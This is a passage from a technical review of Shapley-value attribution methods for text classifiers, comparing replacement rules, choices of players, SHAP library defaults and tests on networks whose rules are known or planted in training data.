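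They also identified a flaw in the method that better language models would not fix. Suppose that BERT gives the original word a probability p, that the classifier scores the original text f, and that its average score with the other replacements is g. On the probability scale, the left-out effect is

$$f - [\,p f + (1-p)\,g\,] = (1-p)(f-g)$$

When "hot" is hidden in "hot air balloons", BERT predicts it with a probability of 0.9997. If BERT's predictions are used to fill the gap, the credit for "hot" is only 0.03% of the difference between the classifier's output with "hot" and its average output with BERT's other predictions. The credit stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

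A Shapley value suffers less from this flaw because it also includes coalitions in which "air" and "balloons" are missing, which makes "hot" harder to guess. In the "San Francisco" example, the conditional left-out effect of "Francisco" is only 0.1, but its Shapley value is 0.5. But Shapley values also depend on how the classifier responds to much more heavily damaged text. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy their BERT classifiers lost on three datasets with one token missing and with about half the tokens missing. MultiRC, the third dataset, contains questions about passages of about 300 tokens.

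| Dataset | One token deleted | One token filled by BERT | About half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3.5 | 2.2 | 16.4 |
| e-SNLI | 4.9 | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| MultiRC | 1.1 | 0.2 | 17.9 |

The last column comes from the samples that LIME uses, which resemble typical Shapley coalitions much more than the single deletions do. Some of the loss is legitimate, because half a review contains less information than a whole one. For LIME, having BERT fill the gaps helped slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though the credits agreed slightly less with words that people had highlighted. Filling looks worse in Hase and colleagues' result for heavy damage, but they compared it with masks and hidden positions as well as deletion. Neither study shows which rule gives the best Shapley values.

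### Deletion, mask or unknown word

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, recommend removing a word by replacing it with the token that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary. They object to deletion because it moves the remaining words closer together and changes how the model relates them. They object to the mask token because the model has learned to replace it with a word that fits, so masking an important word may change the prediction too little. An unknown-word token keeps the position occupied and, they argue, removes the word's influence.

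Their evidence comes from one example sentence. The attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07 in the original, 0.12 after they deleted "is", and 0.08 after they replaced "is" with the unknown-word token. This supports their point about positions, but attention between two words doesn't show how the prediction changes, and the example doesn't cover texts with half the words missing.

Pham and colleagues' results provide a better comparison, although only for single words. Their test fills gaps with BERT instead of using padding, deletion or the unknown-word token, so it doesn't favour any of these three rules in the way described above. The results give only weak support for preferring the unknown-word token. Credits based on it came second of the three on SST-2, with an area of 0.505, and last on e-SNLI, with 0.364, while padding came first on both, with smaller areas of 0.497 and 0.324.

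The objection that classifiers may predict the masked words is harder to dismiss. Hase and colleagues found that masks preserve accuracy, but that could be because the model treats a mask as a missing word or because it fills the word in. Kim and colleagues made the opposite objection, that fine-tuned classifiers lose what they learned about the mask token. Both objections could be partly true, to different degrees in different models. Madsen and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on BoolQ didn't completely erase what RoBERTa had learned about masks, because the training set had only 7,542 examples.

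Even a vector of zeros doesn't always remove a token. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, used a DNA sequence classifier that averages the outputs from all positions before it predicts. A blank or completely masked sequence should have left the model undecided but didn't, so they had to apply the mask again just before the averaging. Text classifiers that average over positions could have the same problem, which an analyst can check for by looking at the reference input's score.

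### Language models without a mask token

Most current large language models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict each token from those before it. This training normally includes no mask token, so analysts must use something else to represent a removed word. *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), which tests explanations of models that reason about images, uses padding tokens in place of the words removed from the question.

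A padding token marks empty space at the end of a text, so there is no reason to expect a model to treat it as a missing word in the middle of a question.

Natural-looking edits can also move a text away from what the model saw in training. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 ways to alter a prompt, points out that this can happen even when an edit preserves the meaning. For example, a typo can split a familiar word into rare fragments.

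Madsen and colleagues suggest telling an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to follow requests, that "[REDACTED]" marks removed content, but they leave masking in autoregressive models to future work. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores a prompt token by how much more probable the response becomes when the token is included. It calculates this from the next-token probabilities that the model already produces.

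*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined these models' errors on realistic benchmarks and found that masking an average of about two of the highest-credited input tokens was enough to turn a model away from its wrong answer. Those tokens may have caused the error, or the masks may have disrupted the prompt. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens would help to show which. The paper's result also comes from masking only a few tokens, whereas a Shapley calculation would remove half the prompt on average. The ranking of replacement rules for BERT and RoBERTa may not hold for these models, but an analyst can repeat Hase and colleagues' test on any model whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

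Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that Guide Labs described in August 2026, has a trained mask because it learns to restore text in which random tokens have been masked. Training draws a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each block of text, so the model is trained on blocks ranging from intact to fully masked (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Its developers use the mask as the reference input for explanations.

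They compute credits with Integrated Gradients, not Shapley values, and say that the model trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word. It did train on the two ends, but the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, which masking alone never produces. Shapley coalitions contain only whole words and masks, so they would suit the model better in this respect.

Because the model is trained to predict each masked token from its context, a visible word can again receive credit for predicting a masked one, even though the developers describe the mask as a learned representation of "no information at this position".

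## Experiments that recompute the credits under other choices

To measure how much the credits depend on the replacement rule or the choice of players, researchers have to change one of them and recalculate the credits for the same classifier and text. The two sets of credits can differ because of estimation error, which more model calls reduce, or because the value functions or the players differ, in which case the two calculations measure different quantities.

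### One review, two replacement rules

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compared two rules for replacing words in the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labelled negative. Random replacement, an interventional rule, uses words from other texts in the dataset, while conditional replacement uses a language model's predictions. Lu took the correct ranking to be "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun", from the word that most supported the negative label to the one that most opposed it.

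Both rules identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words. Random replacement misplaced "plot" and "but" in most cases, even as the number of samples grew, which suggests that too few samples wasn't the only problem. Conditional replacement could also misplace them.

The classifier's scores show how this happens. In one draw, where "practice" replaced "plot", the probability of a negative label was 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief" and 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief", so restoring "plot" lowered the score by 0.48. In another draw, restoring "plot" lowered the score by 0.11, from 0.82 for "script is fun but vague" to 0.71 for "plot is fun but vague". Lu's ranking, however, lists "plot" as the second-strongest reason for the negative label.

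These changes are accurate comparisons of "plot" with "practice" and "script", but Lu considers them misleading because the replacements themselves shift the classifier's output towards the negative label.

### Replacements that carry no information about the label

Lu's solution is to use replacements that tell the classifier nothing about the label. The argument uses a directed kind of interaction, which measures how much the presence of some words changes the information that other words give about the label. A replacement biases the credit if its own information about the label, plus all the directed interactions leading to it, is far from zero. There are too many of these terms to calculate, so Lu looks for a case in which they all vanish. This happens if no combination of words that includes the replacement is informative about the label, which requires at least that

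$$p(y \mid x'_i) = p(y)$$

Here x′ᵢ is the replacement for word i and y is the label. The label's probability must stay at its base rate when the replacement is known. Lu acknowledges that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, "not" might leave the label's probability at its base rate when it is the only known word, but still reverse the effect of the next word.

To avoid estimating the base rate, Lu looks instead for replacements with the highest entropy:

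$$H(x'_i) = -\sum_j p(y_j \mid x'_i)\,\log_2 p(y_j \mid x'_i)$$

Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every label the same probability, so the maximum-entropy criterion matches the original condition only if the labels are equally common. If 90% of reviews are positive, a word that reveals nothing leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A word that lowers this probability to 0.5 is evidence for a negative label, but it gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit.

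Searching for the best replacement in every coalition would take too long. Lu therefore keeps the random or conditional draws and weights each one by its entropy, divided by the maximum so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. In the published algorithm, each sampled change is

$$f(\text{text with word } i) - \hat{H}(x'_i)\, f(\text{text with } x'_i)$$

where Ĥ is the weight. The weight applies only to the second term, and the algorithm doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. As a result, the credits lose two of the Shapley properties. Suppose that a word never affects the score, which is 0.9 with the word and with its replacement. If the replacement has a weight of 0.6, the word gets 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36 instead of zero. The credits also no longer add up to the difference between the complete text's score and the average score of the replacement texts. When weights are below 1, the sum is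 generally too high.

The weighting doesn't reproduce the effect of a neutral replacement either. Suppose a text scores 0.9 with a certain word and 0.5 with a neutral replacement whose weight is 1, a change of 0.4. Two opinionated replacements score 0.95 and 0.05, which also average 0.5. If each has a weight of 0.2, the weighted changes are 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.71 and 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, which average 0.8. Dividing the sum of the weighted replacement scores by the sum of the weights would give 0.5, and the change would again be 0.4.

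Inflated credits can still rank the words well, and Lu's tests use only the rankings.

### Results on five datasets

Lu tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on five datasets: film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews, sentence pairs (SNLI), short requests sorted by intent (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts sorted into 20 topics (20Newsgroup). One of the tests, comprehensiveness, replaces the highest-ranked words with padding and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A ranking scores higher when the fall is larger. The table gives the results for BERT when padding replaced the top 20% of words, averaged over five runs with 100 samples each.

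| Dataset | Random | Random, weighted | Conditional | Conditional, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| SNIPS | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 20Newsgroup | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The weighted versions also did better on the other two measures, the fall in log probability and how well the top words alone preserve the prediction. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 samples, weighting improved both rules on all five datasets with BERT.

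The reported variation between runs was less than 0.02, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences in the table. But the values in the table are averages over hundreds of texts, which can be stable even if the credits for a single text vary between runs.

Lu also trained the language model further on the five datasets so that its replacements would resemble the texts more closely. The conditional credits then did much better in the padding tests. This suggests that some of the credits' earlier poor results came from a poor estimate of the conditional function, not from the function itself.

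### What the padding tests reward

A test that replaces words with padding measures how important they are compared with padding. Credits based on uninformative replacements measure something closer to this than credits based on "practice" or "script" do, so the test may favour Lu's criterion. Lu repeated the tests with deletion and got similar results, which shows that the advantage is not specific to padding. But deletion also compares a word with its absence, not with another word.

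Computing the credits with padding or a mask as the fixed replacement would have been a useful control. Pham and colleagues had found that credits did better when the test removed words the same way the method did. If credits based on padding had matched the weighted ones in Lu's tests, analysts could have used the simpler method and kept all the Shapley properties.

Lu also used these quantitative tests to choose the "correct" ranking of the words in "plot is fun but confusing" from those suggested by NLP researchers. The claim that random replacement misranks "plot" therefore means that this method's ranking disagrees with the one that did best in the tests, which isn't independent evidence of an error. Five words have only 32 coalitions, so Lu could have calculated exact Shapley values with padding and compared them with the chosen ranking.

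A second example in the paper uses a model that adds two inputs, which are always either both 0 or both 1. When the inputs are 1, random and conditional replacement both give each input a credit of 1/2. The credits differ only for combinations that never occur, so the example does not support the case against the standard rules.

Lu also asked an NLP researcher and GPT-4 to rank the words by how much they supported the label. For BERT on film reviews, weighting raised the average rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.10 to 0.23 for random replacement and from 0.12 to 0.18 for conditional replacement. Across all eight combinations of two datasets, two classifiers and two replacement rules, weighting raised the correlation with the human ranking in five and lowered it in three.

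None of the methods had a correlation above 0.25 with the rankings by either the researcher or GPT-4, although those two sets of rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 with each other. The researcher's and GPT-4's rankings did no better than the Shapley rankings in the tests of faithfulness. Low agreement with them therefore doesn't show that the credits are wrong, because a person can rank words by meaning without knowing what a particular classifier responds to.

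### Masks and phrases together

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) changed both the replacement rule and the players. KernelSHAP normally replaces absent words with words from a background dataset of other texts. For a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this gave high credit to a special token that marks the boundary of a text. When that token replaced a word in the middle of a review, it changed the apparent length of the text.

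The researchers replaced the background dataset with mask tokens. This removed the problem and made the calculation 60 times faster, because each coalition needed only one version of the text. But the new credits compare a review with a masked text instead of with other reviews, so they are not estimates of the original credits.

GrammarSHAP also uses a parser to divide each sentence into constituents, the phrases that make up its grammatical structure. At each level of the structure, it treats a whole constituent as present or absent. This produces one set of credits for single words, another for short phrases, and so on up to full sentences.

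On 20 reviews, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds. KernelSHAP took 3,554 seconds when the researchers computed word credits and added them up for each phrase. In reviews with both praise and criticism, GrammarSHAP highlighted both positive and negative phrases, while the summed KernelSHAP credits highlighted only phrases that agreed with the overall prediction.

However, the evidence for better explanations is a visual comparison of a few examples, and Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that they need quantitative measures. The examples also can't show whether the apparent improvement came from the masks or the phrases. Summing word credits computed with masks would have separated the two effects.

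### Sentences as players

*More Than Words* compares two ways of giving credit to sentences. The indirect method computes credits for tokens and adds them up within each sentence. The direct method treats each sentence as a player, so a coalition contains all of a sentence or none of it.

The two methods can disagree even when both are exact. In the earlier example, where any one of three synonyms earns a review 3 points, each word gets a credit of 1. If the first sentence contains "great" and "superb" and the second contains "excellent", the indirect method gives the sentences 2 and 1. When the sentences are the players, whichever returns first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5 on average.

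The study used three datasets: film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles labelled as promotional or neutral. It computed each explanation ten times and measured how much the top 25% of features overlapped between runs. In trained models, the median overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens.

This improvement is mainly a reduction in estimation error. The study used 2,048 coalitions plus two for each player, which is enough to score all 2,048 coalitions of a text with 11 sentences. A text with 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰. When the study used the indirect method, sentence credits often varied more between runs than token credits, so reporting the results by sentence is not enough to make them stable.

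The study also compared credits from two models trained from different random starting weights. The models made nearly the same predictions, so a robust method should give them similar explanations. The median overlap was higher for sentences than for tokens in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but lower in all four that used Wikipedia articles. A second test compared a trained model with one whose layers after the text encoder had random weights. Here a robust method should give different explanations, and the overlap was lower for sentences in 10 of 12 cases.

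The number of features may explain part of the second result. If a text has four sentences, its top 25% is one sentence, and two unrelated rankings will pick different sentences three times out of four. If a text has 200 tokens, two unrelated top groups of 50 will almost always share some tokens, with an average overlap of about 14%. The median overlap between unrelated explanations is therefore lower for sentences than for tokens, even if neither method is more robust.

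In a separate experiment, crowdworkers labelled texts with no highlights, with the top tokens highlighted, or with the top sentences highlighted.

| Highlights | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The accuracy difference between highlighted sentences and highlighted tokens was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, with p-values of 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles against a threshold of 0.017. The paper still concludes that sentences are significantly easier for people to use. Workers were faster with sentences on the Wikipedia task, averaging 2,047 seconds compared with 3,134 for tokens, although the times varied widely. For film reviews, workers were less accurate with either kind of highlight than with none.

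### Coalitions that follow a syntax tree

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps words as players but limits the allowed coalitions using a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "truly great film", "film" is at the top, "great" below it and "truly" at the bottom. An allowed coalition at any level contains every word from the higher levels, any selection of words from its own level, and no words from lower levels.

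SyntaxShap averages the changes a word makes when it joins the allowed coalitions from its own level in the tree and above. With the scores from the first worked example, "film" joins only the empty text and adds 0. "Great" adds 2 to both the empty text and "film", so it gets 2. "Truly" adds 0 to both the empty text and "film" and 1 to "great film", so it gets 1/3. A weighted variant divides each word's credit by its level.

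| Method | "truly" | "great" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 3 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.33 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.11 |

The credits no longer add up to the total score of 3 because SyntaxShap leaves out some coalitions and weights the rest differently. Amara and colleagues instead attribute this to language models' scores sometimes falling when words are added to the input, but ordinary Shapley values add up to the total even then, as they do for any value function. SyntaxShap needs fewer model calls than an exact Shapley calculation, but it would give different credits even with unlimited calls.

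The researchers tested next-token predictions by GPT-2, an early language model, and Mistral 7B, a larger one. They kept the highest-ranked half of the words, hid the rest from the model's attention, and measured how much the combined probability of the ten likeliest next tokens dropped, where a smaller drop is better.

| Model and dataset | SyntaxShap | Sampled Shapley values | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
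| Mistral 7B, factual statements | 0.638 | 0.786 | 0.711 |
| Mistral 7B, short stories | 0.612 | 0.723 | 0.657 |
| Mistral 7B, negations | 0.499 | 0.684 | 0.574 |
| GPT-2, factual statements | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.572 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 0.357 | 0.284 | 0.578 |
| GPT-2, negations | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.501 |

SyntaxShap did better than sampled Shapley values with Mistral 7B and worse with GPT-2. The Mistral results are hard to interpret because the sampled Shapley values did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Something other than the choice of coalitions may have affected those values. For example, their code came from a different software library, which may have replaced absent tokens differently.

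Amara and colleagues also repeated the test with random tokens in place of the hidden words. The methods kept their relative positions. Results changed little for Mistral 7B and were slightly worse for GPT-2. This check changed the replacement rule only in the test, so it doesn't show how much the credits depend on the rule used to compute them.

### What the SHAP library does by default

Analysts who use standard software often keep its default replacement rule and word grouping. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its text masker replaces absent words with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It creates one masked version of the text for each coalition and does not average over replacements. The default is therefore a fixed reference, not the conditional function in Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

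One setting allows a single mask to replace a whole run of absent words. The reference input for "plot is fun but confusing" is then one ellipsis. Restoring "fun" produces "... fun ...", so the text changes in length as well as content. The credit for "fun" therefore includes the model's response to the extra ellipsis and the word's new position, which it wouldn't if each word had its own mask.

The library's general explainer chooses an algorithm to suit the model and the masker. In an older SHAP example for film reviews, it chooses the partition explainer when given a tokenizer. This algorithm arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups and divides credit first between the largest groups, then within them. Its documentation calls the results Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players in groups. They equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models but may differ when words interact.

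Suppose the tree in the three-synonym example groups "great" with "superb" and leaves "excellent" by itself. The pair and "excellent" each get 1.5, and the two words in the pair get 0.75 each. "Excellent" now has twice the credit of either synonym, although the model treats all three alike. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) similarly say that the method's usefulness for images depends critically on how the features are grouped.

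Grouping can also help with correlated words. If "San" and "Francisco" form a group, their combined credit depends only on texts in which both are present or both are absent. Dividing that credit between them still requires texts with only one of the two.

The name for the partition explainer's output is disputed. A contributor to SHAP's GitHub repository argues that the explainer computes Winter values, which extend Owen values to several levels of nested groups. An official SHAP notebook, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, also calls the results "binary Winter values" and computes ordinary Shapley values separately, with a flat grouping. Reporting the partition explainer's output simply as "Shapley values" leaves out the tree it depends on.

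Limiting the number of model calls adds estimation error. In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500 evaluations per text. With a balanced tree, 16 tokens need about 170 evaluations and 32 tokens need about 680. When the algorithm reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining credit with whole groups, then passes it down to their tokens without testing them separately. According to *Partition explainer*, an older SHAP notebook, the library's exact, permutation and partition explainers would all agree if the limit were infinite. This applies when they use the same tree, since a different tree changes the values themselves.

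The limit may have affected the GrammarSHAP comparison. The researchers found the partition explainer fast, at 2 seconds per text, but too coarse to separate the contributions within a sentence. If they used the default limit, some of that coarseness may have come from stopping early on long reviews. Rerunning the explainer with a higher limit would show how much of the coarseness comes from the tree.

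## Tests on models whose rules are known

Recomputing credits under other choices shows how much they differ, but not which of them describe the model correctly. Judging that requires knowing which words the model used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary classifier. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) used a pointing game, which checks whether the highest credit falls where the testers expect the evidence to be. It found that SHAP did best and that LIME did no better than random credits, but the answers counted as correct in such a game are only assumptions about the classifier.

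Assumptions about which words a model uses can be wrong. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that predicted a beer's palate rating from a written review. For one review, SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, which a human judge could easily have accepted. But the network had used neither word, and the only relevant word it had used was "gorgeous".

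Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a task that only one rule solves. If the model makes no mistakes, they have good reason to believe it follows the rule, and can check whether the credits reflect it.

### Strings that only one rule can sort

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones in three artificial languages. In the identity-rule language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. In the bracket language, round and square brackets must close in the right order. In the palindrome language, the second half of a string mirrors the first but uses a separate set of symbols, as in "abBA".

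The corrupted strings differ from well-formed ones as little as possible, for example by a single bracket, so a network can't tell them apart by a simpler cue such as how often each symbol occurs. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test strings. They were LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, with one layer of 20 hidden units. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similar results.

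All three rules are about pairs of symbols, so Jumelet and Zuidema tested methods that score pairs, including the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. They did not test Shapley values for single symbols.

They measured success by the Average Relative Rank. For each symbol that the rule links to a partner, they ranked its interactions with the other symbols and noted the partner's position on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), then averaged these positions. Random interactions score about 0.5. In "[()]", each bracket has three possible partners, so the correct one scores 0, 0.5 or 1. If it ranks first for three of the brackets and second for the fourth, the string scores 3.5/4 = 0.875.

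The tests compared eight ways of replacing hidden symbols. One used a vector of zeros, and another used a fixed mapping that turned the whole string into a different well-formed one, for example "[()]" into "([])" or "abBA" into "cdDC". Others averaged the interactions over either well-formed or corrupted reference strings. The interventional versions drew symbols by their overall frequency, by their frequency at each position, or jointly from a training string. The conditional version drew them from strings that shared the visible symbols. Each cell of the table gives the Shapley interaction index first and the Shapley-Taylor index second.

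| Reference | Identity rule | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.70, 0.83 | 0.555, 0.583 | 0.472, 0.472 |
| Fixed mapping | not reported | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.933, 0.921 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.921, 0.876 | 1.000, 0.999 |
| Corrupted strings | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.895, 0.820 | 0.892, 0.917 |
| Interventional, overall frequency | not reported | 0.876, 0.881 | 0.804, 0.760 |
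| Interventional, frequency by position | not reported | 0.885, 0.906 | 0.817, 0.792 |
| Interventional, joint | not reported | 0.923, 0.952 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Conditional | not reported | 0.989, 0.991 | 1.000, 0.999 |

Zero vectors did worst in every language, and for palindromes they did slightly worse than chance. Conditional sampling recovered the rule almost perfectly in both languages where it was tried. But these languages are so small that the researchers could generate every string up to a certain length and pick out the ones that matched, which nobody can do for English.

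The reference mattered more than the Shapley formula. A simpler method hides both symbols of a pair and measures how far the model's score falls, without averaging over coalitions. It also scored 1.000 on brackets with the fixed mapping, but only 0.684 with zero vectors.

### A perfect score for pairs, and zero for every bracket

The fixed mapping works so well on brackets because it breaks the string whenever it replaces only one member of a matching pair. Suppose a network gives every well-formed string, such as "[()]", a score of 1 and all other strings 0. If the mapping swaps each hidden bracket in "[()]" for the other type, the string stays well-formed only when the two members of each matching pair are both visible or both hidden, which happens in 4 of the 16 coalitions. The Shapley interaction index is then 4/3 for each matching pair and 1/3 for any other pair, so the correct partner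 always ranks first.

The Shapley value of each bracket, however, is exactly zero. The complete string and the reference are both well-formed, so there is no difference in score to divide, and each bracket's positive and negative changes cancel. An analyst who used this reference and reported one number per bracket would not detect the rule. A high Average Relative Rank is therefore evidence about interactions, but it doesn't show that word-level credits computed with the same reference are reliable.

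### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema also tested a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are linguistically acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens, which allowed exact calculations. Nobody knows what rule such a model follows, so they compared the interactions with the output of a parser. The Average Relative Rank now measured how strongly each word interacted with the word it depends on grammatically.

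| Reference | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.746 | 0.741 |
| Padding | 0.668 | 0.708 |
| Interventional, overall frequency | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Interventional, joint | 0.696 | 0.658 |

All of these scores are well above chance, but zero vectors, the worst choice in the artificial languages, gave the highest score for both indices. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem, meaning that success on a small, controlled task may not carry over to a large model of natural language.

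The researchers suggest that either the small tests don't predict how the methods behave on larger models, or they do and RoBERTa relies on grammatical dependencies less than expected. The scores can't show which is right, because a method that described RoBERTa perfectly would still score badly if RoBERTa didn't use the parser's links. The comparison also leaves out the two references that did best on brackets. The fixed mapping has no obvious equivalent in English, where "sugar" has no opposite type, and the researchers left conditional sampling to future work.

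Failures in the artificial languages are easier to interpret than successes. The poor scores for zero vectors show that this reference can fail to reveal a rule that a network almost certainly follows, so it is not a safe default. The good scores for conditional sampling come from tiny networks that had learned one rule perfectly, and may not carry over to a sentiment classifier, which combines many partial cues and sometimes gets the answer wrong.

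### Networks built by hand

Perfect accuracy shows how a network classifies valid strings, but its Shapley values also depend on how it treats hidden symbols. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this uncertainty by setting the networks' weights by hand. Two of the networks detect whether a string contains any of four patterns, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. They classify every valid string identically, but the first keeps counts of letters and patterns, while the second simulates an automaton, a machine that keeps track only of which of a few states it is in.

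Hao tested five attribution methods and found that all produced misleading results. None of the five computes Shapley values, but the description of the networks is detailed enough to work them out. The string "aacb" contains the pattern of "a" followed by "b", and the "c" is irrelevant. Let the score be 1 if the network detects a pattern and 0 if it doesn't.

If hidden letters are deleted, both networks score 1 when the "b" and at least one "a" remain. If a hidden letter is instead replaced with a vector of zeros, the automaton network returns to its starting state and loses everything it has read, so it detects the pattern only if the last three letters are all visible.

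| Letter | Credit with deletion, either network | Credit with zero vectors, automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| first "a" | 0.17 | 0 |
| second "a" | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| "c" | 0 | 0.33 |
| "b" | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With zero vectors as the reference input, the irrelevant "c" gets as much credit as the "b". This result comes entirely from the network's response to an input outside its language. Sampling error and poor training can't explain it, because the Shapley values are exact and the network never makes a mistake on a valid string.

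### Words planted in training data

Researchers can also plant a rule in ordinary text, which brings the test closer to real use. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to some of the film reviews and online comments used for training, so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined it. In the others, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on the order in which they appeared.

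The researchers confirmed that BERT had learned each rule by testing it on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. BERT was at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while a BERT model trained on the original data did no better than chance. A good explanation of the first model should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

The study did not compute Shapley values, but its results for Integrated Gradients show how much the reference can affect the credit a single decisive token receives. The table gives the share of texts in which the planted token ranked first, using the model's score before it is converted to a probability.

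| Reference | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 29% | 59% |
| Mask | 71% | 99% |
| Padding | 79% | 28% |

Padding was the best of the three on short reviews and the worst on long ones, although the kind of model and the planted rule were the same. These percentages don't apply to Shapley values, but they suggest that an analyst should repeat such a test for each new dataset.

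In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) included SHAP in a similar experiment. They chose two words at random and, without changing the texts, gave every training text that contained both words the label that was less common among those texts. The resulting classifiers followed this planted rule for an average of 95% of the texts it covered. The researchers then counted how many of the two words appeared among each method's top-ranked words.

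On decision trees, SHAP and LIME did better than a simple greedy method that looks for the words whose removal changes the output most. On most of the more complex models, the greedy method did best. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the rule depends on an interaction, which the greedy method ignores. The greedy method probably did well because the planted words work like "thumbs up" in the earlier example. Removing either word shows the full effect of the pair, but each word gets only half of that effect as Shapley credit, and sampling error can obscure the smaller value more easily. Running SHAP with more samples would show how much of the gap comes from sampling error.

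These classifiers received only a list of the words in each text, without their order. Removing a word therefore produced a familiar kind of input, so the test avoids the problem of choosing a mask and can't help solve it. The test can also score explanations wrongly when words are correlated. If a planted word always occurs with another, the classifier may learn the other one, and an explanation that correctly points to it will score lower. Sippy and colleagues argue that this affects all methods equally over many random choices of words, so the scores can rank methods but can't measure how accurate any of them is. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting tokens that didn't occur in the original data.

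### A network that discards most of the review

Camburu and colleagues tested SHAP's credits for single words on the beer-rating network that had relied on "gorgeous", without having to plant a rule in it. The network's first part selects a few words from a review, and its second part predicts the rating from those words alone.

A discarded word can still influence the prediction if the network uses its selection as a code. For example, it might select only "very" to signal that the review contained "very good". To exclude such cases, the researchers fed each selection back into the network as if it were a complete review, and kept the review only if the network selected the same words again. This eliminated 16% of reviews for appearance, 72% for aroma and 39% for palate. They also required each review to have at least one clearly relevant word, defined as one whose removal changed the predicted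 rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the remaining reviews, no discarded word should rank above a clearly relevant one.

| Error by SHAP | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discarded word ranked first | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| A discarded word ranked above a clearly relevant one | 16.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |

LIME ranked a discarded word above a clearly relevant one more often, in 14% to 32% of reviews. Sampling error probably accounts for some of SHAP's mistakes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later account of the test, reports that SHAP used 10,000 samples for reviews of about 240 tokens. Yang and colleagues found that rankings were still unstable with 8,000 samples.

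But some of these errors may be correct Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9 because of "very good". The exact credits are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" gets more credit than "very" because it raises the score whenever "very" or "good" is hidden. The beer network can behave the same way, since it may select different words when some of the words it first chose are hidden.

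Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their test for methods meant to find the words a model used in one particular text, and that SHAP has a different purpose. The error rates measure how often a reader would be wrong to treat SHAP's ranking as a list of those words, not how often SHAP miscalculated.

### Tests on language models

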